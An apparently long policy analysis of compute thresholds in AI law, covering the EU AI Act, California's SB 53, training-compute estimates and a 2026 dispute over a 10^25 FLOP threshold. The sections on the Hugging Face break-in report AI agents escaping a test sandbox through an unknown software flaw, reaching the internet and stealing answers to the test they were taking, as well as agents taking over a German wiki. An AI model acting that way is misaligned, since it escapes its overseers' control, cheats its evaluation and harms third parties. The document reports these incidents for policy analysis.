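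The comparison shows that the choice of training data can matter more than a very large difference in compute. But these tests don't measure danger, and Pan and colleagues' model can analyse sequences but not generate new ones, a design they chose partly for biosecurity reasons.

Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. Scale does help somewhat. For example, xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmarks, and larger versions of Evo 2 were better at completing genes.

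An alternative is to rate the tools directly. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that assessed 57 leading tools for dangerous capabilities and potential misuse. That index rated 13 of them Red, meaning high concern, and another 15 Amber, meaning they needed individual follow-up. Since few biological models are known to have passed 10^23 FLOP, the order's threshold would probably have missed most of the 13.

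A fixed biological threshold would also have covered more models each year, whether or not they were dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a range of 2- to 6-fold. At 3.7-fold, their compute rises from 10^22 to 10^23 operations in 21 months.

Safeguards are concentrated in the models that general thresholds already cover. In Epoch AI's survey, 95 per cent of frontier language models had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models. Most biological tools pose limited risk, which makes the gap less alarming, but the few dangerous ones have little protection.

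General and specialised models can also be dangerous together. Halstead wrote that novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully, because doing so takes scientific knowledge and programming skill, but that a general-purpose model might one day do this work for them. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that agents could already choose and operate several such tools at a basic level. A threshold that leads to better safeguards on the largest general models may therefore prevent novices from using some small tools, but it would do little to stop experts who can run the tools themselves.

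Some defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. Halstead recommends that governments require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. In the formula above, this raises d for every model, though he adds that screening will have to improve as the design tools do.

### Fraud, deepfakes and other harms from small models

Another objection is that compute thresholds ignore much of the harm that AI already does. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. They also judged that open models substantially increase the risk of sexual images being made without the subject's consent. Both findings date from early 2024, when no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, so neither harm requires a model trained with that much compute.

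Defenders of thresholds agree, but reply that thresholds are not meant to address these harms. Pistillo and colleagues want thresholds to identify the most capable models, which could cause extreme harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons and may have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet seen. This aim can be narrow, as in California's law, which defines catastrophic risk to cover only harm from a single incident. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would not meet that definition, even though they would do twice the $1 billion of damage it requires.

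The reply works for fraud and deepfakes, which legislators can address through laws on those acts, whatever model the offender used. It works less well for biology. Thresholds are meant for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Sexual deepfakes don't cause harm on that scale, but a biological tool that helped somebody start a pandemic would. It would fall outside the thresholds' purpose only because it is specialised. Legislators whose main concern is mass casualties therefore can't ignore specialised models.

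### Evidence on compute and dangerous skills

The most direct evidence for a compute threshold would be a chart of models' scores on cyber or biology tests against their training compute. A short search found no such chart, though one may exist.

The closest evidence is a dashboard from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that tracks scores on biology-related tests over more than three years for models from nine companies. Frontier models have surpassed the human-expert baselines, and their scores are still rising. But training compute increased over those years while algorithms and post-training also improved, so the trend can't show how much of the rise came from compute. The AI Security Institute plotted cyber performance against inference compute, not training compute.

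Researchers could separate these influences by giving the same tests of dangerous skills to a family of models that differ only in size. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) calls for a related experiment, which would test on ordinary hardware whether dangerous capabilities emerge without frontier-scale compute. For cyberattacks, the experiment would measure how quickly a model finds a flaw and how often it produces a working exploit.

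The choice of test would matter as much as the range of models. One benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests whether a model has hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Larger models might well score higher simply because they remember more. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar criticism of an OpenAI study of biological threats, which compared getting information from a language model with getting it from the internet. An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and equipment, and the study did not test whether a model could help with those.

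## Which models have the thresholds caught and missed?

A compute threshold is over-inclusive when it covers models that lawmakers had no reason to worry about, and under-inclusive when it misses models they meant to cover. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP has mostly been over-inclusive, while the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP has mostly been under-inclusive and in 2026 missed some of the most capable models on the market.

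### The models above 10^25

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, GPT-4 and very few other models were above it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were at or above the threshold. It thought another 22 were probably below but could not rule them out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the 33, and nine other developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, had trained the rest. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, so the number has probably grown a good deal since mid-2025.

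Many of these models fit poorly in a tier that the AI Act reserves for capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Six of the 33 had compute estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including Inflection-2 from 2023 and Mistral Large from early 2024, and newer models far surpassed both. Three others, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. They may make deception easier, but they offer no obvious help with breaking into a network or building a weapon.

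Counts like this one are also biased towards understating how many models a threshold misses. Developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated it for several models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. An unusually efficient model scores well for its compute, so estimates based on its scores will tend to be too high.

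### Forecasts for 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how quickly the number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would grow. The first model in its data to exceed the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected each year's largest training run from spending on chips, the computing power that a dollar buys and the length of training runs. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below the largest run much as it had been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed the threshold.

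| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The first two columns are running totals of notable models, which are widely used, highly cited, very expensive or otherwise important. They exclude later versions built on the same training run. The last column covers a single year and is an assumption in Epoch AI's forecast, based mainly on past trends. It shows roughly how many models a relative threshold would cover if it were set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. In the median scenario, that number grows by 11 per cent a year, slowly enough for a regulator to keep up, while the number of models above the fixed threshold grows from one to more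 than 200 in five years.

A relative threshold can miss leading models, though. The largest model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate reach it. The threshold rightly excludes Inflection-2 and Mistral Large, but it also excludes GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of its time.

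The forecast for 10^26 may also prove too high. In its median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3, that would give a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. In that month, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may well exist, because developers disclose so little. But if the largest runs have grown this slowly, the 10^26 threshold will start to cover too many models later than the forecast suggests, and the more urgent question is which capable models remain below it.

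### DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek produced the best-known examples. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 followed that December. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by post-training V3, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 includes o1, though only as a speculative entry, and does not include any DeepSeek model.

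Post-training is very unlikely to have brought R1's total to 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and at the time post-training was usually a small fraction of the total.

Neither the EU's duties nor California's applied when R1 came out, so DeepSeek avoided no obligation by staying below the thresholds. Even if the AI Act's duties had applied, its compute presumption would not have covered R1, although a model roughly level with o1 arguably had the "high-impact capabilities" that the Act is concerned with. The European Commission could have designated R1 anyway, but no one could have done so under the American state laws.

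### GPT-5 and the model before it

OpenAI was less short of chips than DeepSeek, yet Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

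This comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. European rules exclude experiments from the total, so a company can spend nearly twice as much on compute to build a better model, and the new model's official total can still be lower than its predecessor's.

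Whether GPT-5 passed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is unknown. SemiAnalysis maintains that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If both are right, OpenAI would have needed another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in post-training, 1.6 times the compute of the original run, to reach the threshold. That seems unlikely but not impossible.

GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. Mertens and colleagues used a rough figure of 4 × 10^27, 40 times the threshold. In a later article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. That would also put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence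 whether GPT-4.5, one of the most expensive models of 2025, met California's definition.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, which would have led to 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period. Three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. So between March 2023 and September 2025, the European threshold covered most of the best models, but they fell below the American one.

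Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training compute could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year without becoming a large part of the budget. Developers would then have to increase total compute again, and the model after GPT-5 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

### The Claude models of 2026

In a December 2026 post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier.

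This is the strongest evidence that the American threshold misses the models it was written for, because it comes from someone with inside knowledge. But the post gives no total for any individual model, so outsiders can't tell which frontier models had passed 10^26, or whether the rest were just under it or far below. McCandlish also has a position to support, since Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. Still, a company gains little by volunteering that the law overlooks its own products, and the claim fits what Epoch AI found for the models of 2023 to 2025.

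The table brings the cases together. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are outside estimates or come from the 6ND rule.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 2024 and 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 for pretraining | Very unlikely | No |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
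| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^27 | Yes | Unclear |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Probably | Unclear |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Below 10^26 | Not stated | No |

Grok 4 is the only model here that is clearly above the American threshold, and evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5.

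### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested what the laws require when something goes wrong. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with some safeguards off and no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

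California's law was the only one of the three state acts in force. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the law's "reporting threshold". There are two explanations for why the law did not cover the incident, and they imply different fixes.

The first has nothing to do with compute. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) blame the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

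Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's agents arguably met the first two of these conditions. The agents got around their restrictions and used stolen answers, although it is unclear whether they tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third condition is harder to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial damage and no injuries. Arnold and Llerena also consider the rule circular, because a developer has to report an incident only if it shows a raised risk, but officials often need the report to find out whether it does.

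The second explanation comes from McCandlish, who writes that a review California published in November 2026 found that the law did not cover the incident because it relied on the compute threshold. On this account, the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they were not frontier models under California law and the incident definition did not apply. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

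Both explanations can be correct, because the models have to be above the compute threshold and the event has to fit the definition of an incident. If both are, changing only the threshold or only the definition would not have been enough. OpenAI could still have argued that nobody was hurt and the agents deceived no one if the threshold had been 10^25, or that the models were too small if the definition had been broader.

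The same reasoning applies to State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, which Pho says Wiener wishes Newsom had signed. The bill was stricter than the 2025 law in most respects, but it also started at 10^26 operations and added a cost test. A model too small for the 2025 law would therefore generally have been too small for the 2024 bill.

### The same incident under European law

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable in Europe, and OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about it. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents, so this conclusion assumes that at least one of the models involved was in that category. That assumption is much safer than assuming a model met California's threshold, which is ten times higher.

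Bastians and Herbosch warn, however, that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. European law is weaker on models that have not been released. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties begin once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased internal research model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it is unclear how the rule applies to a model that escapes from a test its developer believed to be contained. Some lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed an update.

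The question of harm also complicates reporting in Europe. In a separate case covered by TNW, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable damage. TNW points out that such an event triggers no obvious reporting deadline, but OpenAI filed a report anyway.

So Europe's lower compute threshold did help, because the doubt about the duty to report did not come from the models' size. But the threshold did not address unreleased models, which are often a developer's most capable ones. California's law handles these better, since a model can count as a frontier model before anyone outside the company uses it. A law that combined Europe's threshold with California's treatment of unreleased models would have left OpenAI with fewer arguments than either law did.

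### What California's review recommends

California's Government Operations Agency carried out the November review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces the review's recommendations and links them to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

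The main proposal on scope is for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents and prove that they can shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

If "all AI companies" is meant literally, at least the baseline standards would apply regardless of training compute. They would then cover efficient frontier models like those McCandlish describes. They would also apply to every small developer of a harmless model, and independent testing at every stage is expensive. The announcement also mentions oversight for "powerful" models, which suggests that the state does not intend to treat all companies alike. If so, legislators still have to define "powerful", and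 compute will be one possible criterion.

According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise lawmakers, starting in 2027, on redefining the law's scope in light of new technology and research.

### What still applies to a missed model

A model below a compute threshold can still have obligations, depending on how the law combines its tests. Tests that a model or developer must meet in addition to the threshold can only narrow the law's coverage. California's revenue test, for example, reduces the burden of over-inclusion but doesn't extend the law to a rich company's efficient model that falls below the threshold. To cover models that the threshold misses, a law needs an alternative route, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

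The EU has two further safeguards. The first is a lower tier for general-purpose models, which starts at 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would be far above that, and the provider of such a model must provide at least a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, even if it publishes the weights. The second is a rule that a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model. If OpenAI did build GPT-5 on GPT-4o, GPT-5 started out above 10^25, however much compute post-training added.

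California has no lower tier, but some of its duties apply to the developer rather than to a particular model. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10^26 operations, and it keeps that status when its next model is smaller. The law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. A large frontier developer must also maintain a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Much of that framework, such as server security and a procedure for responding to incidents, will in practice cover the company's smaller models too.

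However, legislators deliberately kept the legal duties for those smaller models weak. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, they addressed opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer and must publish and follow a framework. It would still not have to publish a transparency report for a frontier Claude model that used 9 × 10^25 operations.

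## Should the number rise, fall or follow the frontier?

The right direction to move an ageing compute threshold depends on what lawmakers want it to find.

If lawmakers are worried about a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, the threshold has to fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If lawmakers are worried about the newest models because nobody yet understands them, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Pistillo and colleagues report that the training compute of notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. After three years at these rates, a threshold aimed at the fixed ability would be 23 times lower than at the start, and one aimed at the frontier would be 64 to 125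 times higher.

The existing laws mix the two aims. The EU AI Act reserves its upper tier for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is a frontier aim and an argument for raising its 10^25 threshold. California's law calls the models it covers "frontier models", but it defines catastrophic risk by an amount of harm that stays the same however good the best models become. That is closer to the fixed-ability aim and an argument for lowering its 10^26 threshold.

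### Efficiency spreads old abilities and extends new ones

Better training methods cause both worries at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapting a model that Tucker and colleagues (2020) had built for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They write the performance a developer gets for its money as

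p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the amount invested in training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of chips, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the algorithms. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of this improvement. The access effect lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance every developer gets for the same investment, including those who already spend the most.

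They imagine three kinds of developer reaching a hypothetical Capability X. Large investors reach it first. As efficiency improves, companies with moderate budgets reach it, and eventually individuals and academic groups do too. By then the large investors are well beyond X and may have discovered another dangerous capability.

If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability about every 8 months, and the operations a dollar buys double about every 2.1 years, the cost of training a model with that ability halves about every 6 months. At that rate, an ability that first costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million after three years and four months, and $10,000 in under seven years. A company that kept spending $100 million on each model would have 100 times as much effective compute per model after the same three years and four months.

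This simple version assumes that all developers keep their spending constant, share the same methods and can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leading companies increase their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which widens their lead. But if a leading company publishes its model's weights, or someone steals them, other people get the model's abilities immediately, without a new training run that could cross a threshold.

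Whether an old ability stays worth regulating depends partly on how well people can defend against it. The owners of the strongest models may be able to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. If so, a level of hacking skill that was alarming in one year may be tolerable three years later, and a threshold aimed at it could safely rise. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Such an ability remains dangerous as it spreads, which favours a falling threshold.

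Performance ceilings are another reason to lower the threshold over time. On some tasks, models become good enough that further improvement is hardly useful, as happened with recognising handwritten digits in the early 2000s. Once the leading developers reach that point, smaller developers catch up, and regulators who watch only the newest models miss most of those that can do the task.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". A frontier threshold can therefore warn governments early about an ability, but it does little about that ability once smaller developers have it.

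### Three designs on the same models

Suppose a regulator starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in a year when the largest training run uses 10^26. A developer of ordinary skill needs 10^25 FLOP to train a model with a certain dangerous ability. The regulator can choose among three designs:

- **Fixed line:** the threshold stays at 10^25.
- **Scheduled fall:** the threshold halves every 8 months, which takes it to 4.4 × 10^23 after three years.
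- **Relative line:** the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run so far. If the largest run triples each year, it reaches 2.7 × 10^27 after three years, and the threshold reaches 2.7 × 10^26.

The table applies them to an invented set of 130 models released three years later. By then an ordinary developer needs 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the dangerous ability, and a very efficient one needs a tenth of that.

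| Kind of model | Number | Training compute (FLOP) | Has the ability? | Fixed line | Scheduled fall | Relative line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest flagships | 2 | 2.7 × 10^27 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient flagships, nearly as capable | 2 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Other large companies' models | 15 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
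| Video generators | 8 | 2 × 10^25 | No | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Start-ups' general models | 60 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Badly trained models | 40 | 10^24 | No | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Very efficient small models | 3 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Models covered** | | | | **27** | **127** | **2** |

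The scheduled fall works best for a regulator worried about the fixed ability. It covers 79 of the 82 models that have the ability, while the fixed line covers 19 and the relative line 2. But the regulator also examines 48 harmless models, compared with 8 under the fixed line.

A regulator worried about the frontier wants to cover the four flagships. The line that falls on a schedule covers them along with 123 other models, and the fixed line covers them along with 23. The relative line covers only two of the four, because the efficient developers used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The choice of fraction matters as much as the decision to use a relative line, since a line set at a hundredth of the largest run would also cover the other two flagships and the 15 models from other large companies.

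A falling threshold also places a proportionally heavier burden on smaller companies. Suppose that examining a model costs $1 million, and that 10^25 operations cost $14 million at the start and get cheaper at the usual rate. After three years, training one of the largest flagship models costs about $1.4 billion, so the examination adds less than 0.1 per cent. A start-up's model costs about $1.6 million to train, so the examination adds more than 60 per cent. A training run exactly at the scheduled threshold costs about $230,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the examination. The duties therefore need to get cheaper as the threshold falls, for example by requiring only a short standard test.

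A schedule also relies on a forecast of the halving time, which is very uncertain. If the halving time is 4 months, the ability will take only 2 × 10^22 FLOP to reach after three years, and the scheduled threshold will be 23 times too high. If it is 14 months, the threshold will be almost four times too low. The schedule also has no obvious end point. After ten years, the threshold would be 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in about nine days.

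The relative threshold avoids these forecasts but depends on information that companies rarely publish. A developer can't tell whether it is within a tenth of the largest run unless it knows how much compute its rivals used, so the regulator would have to collect those totals and announce a figure each year. One very large run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt every other developer.

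A single threshold cannot address both concerns for long, so a regulator that has both could set two. Models above the relative threshold would get thorough scrutiny, and models above only the falling threshold would get the short test.

### Who can change the number

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the EU's 10^25 threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under powers that legislators granted in advance. It may do this when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the threshold should follow the frontier,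 but better algorithms could be a reason to lower it, so the Commission could justify moving it either way.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology on the law's definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027.

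Those recommendations are not binding, so legislators would have to pass a bill to adopt them, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If the threshold is aimed at a fixed level of ability and the compute needed to reach that level halves every 8 months, each year of delay leaves the threshold too high by another factor of 2.8. The slower process does protect companies from an official suddenly extending the law to them.

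The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a threshold that would, in effect, have risen automatically once models with published weights became powerful enough. The rule required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

This made sense for an export rule, because refusing to sell a foreign buyer a model achieves little if the buyer can download a better one. It would make less sense for a safety rule, because publishing a dangerous model would exempt every weaker closed model without making any of them safer. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the export rule, days before companies had to start complying.

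No government appears to have changed a 10^25 or 10^26 threshold after adopting it, except when President Trump revoked the federal order. Lawmakers have changed other parts of their laws, as New York did when it dropped its cost test.

### The dispute over 10^25 in autumn 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower American threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The obligations would apply to a developer only if it meets two conditions:

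- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Such a developer would have to test its models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme. The revenue figure matches California's and is five times the roughly $100 million that Anthropic suggested in an earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*.

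On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the costs would fall most heavily on smaller developers and so help the best-funded laboratories.

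The objection depends on the size conditions, which EconoTimes does not mention. The table applies the framework and California's law to four invented companies. Each earns all its revenue from AI and has trained one model.

| Company | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending | Anthropic's framework | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |
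| Ambitious start-up | 1.5 × 10^26 | $50 million | $400 million | Not covered | Lighter duties |
| Rich laboratory with no product | 1.5 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Covered | Lighter duties |
| Large company with an efficient model | 5 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $4 billion | Covered | Not covered |

Under the framework, neither start-up has any obligations. The ambitious one could even have fewer obligations than it does now, because the draft bill would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a bill that kept the 10^25 line but dropped the size conditions. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If the bill includes the size conditions, it would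 exempt ordinary start-ups.

Few companies meet both conditions today. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the draft, counts only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That may be too few, since Epoch AI had found twelve developers with models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and some of those not on the list are also very large companies.

Sacks also said "eventually", and his point gets stronger over time. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million on the earlier assumptions, or 1.4 per cent of a $1 billion research budget. Almost any company big enough to meet the size condition can afford one, so the compute condition will exclude fewer of them each year. The revenue figure rises with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will pass it. But a company will still need half a billion dollars in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research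 budget to meet the size condition, and most of Silicon Valley is far from having either.

His comparison with 10^27 FLOP is weaker. A threshold at that level would miss even the largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, which used about half that much compute. Some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26, according to McCandlish.

The two sides also have different aims. Sacks considers the proposed threshold too low relative to the leading models, which is a frontier argument. Anthropic bases its figure on the compute it understands a potentially dangerous model to need, which is a fixed-ability argument, and it accepts that this amount may fall. The size conditions answer Sacks's objection, but they are hard to justify on Anthropic's own reasoning. A dangerous ability is no safer in the hands of a company with little revenue, and efficiency gains bring such abilities within reach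 of the companies that the conditions exempt.

The threshold's starting value may matter less than how easily officials could correct it. The framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense. The draft bill looks less flexible because, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

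Anthropic has told lawmakers it will rewrite the draft bill's wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as putting the framework's ideas into legislative language but leaving out some of what the company wants. If the final bill overrides the state thresholds without a yearly review of its own, the United States would have a single compute threshold that only Congress could change.

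## What could be used instead of compute, or alongside it?

Rather than only moving a compute threshold, lawmakers could classify models by another measure, such as what a model can do, how many people use it or how much its developer spends. Some of these measures can be applied only after a model is on the market, and some are expensive or easy to cheat. The choice of measure also affects which companies the law covers.

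### Tests for dangerous abilities

The most direct alternative is to test models and regulate those that can do dangerous things. Heim and Koessler rated test results a better guide to risk than compute. A good test would detect the ability to break into a company's network as readily in a small model as in a large one.

In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against making a law's coverage depend on the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If legal duties begin when a developer discovers such an ability, developers have a reason not to look for one, or not to disclose what they find. That would be especially harmful now, because much of what the public knows about these models comes from the companies' own testing. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers disagree about which results should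 cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should help settle that disagreement, so a law's coverage shouldn't depend on settling it first.

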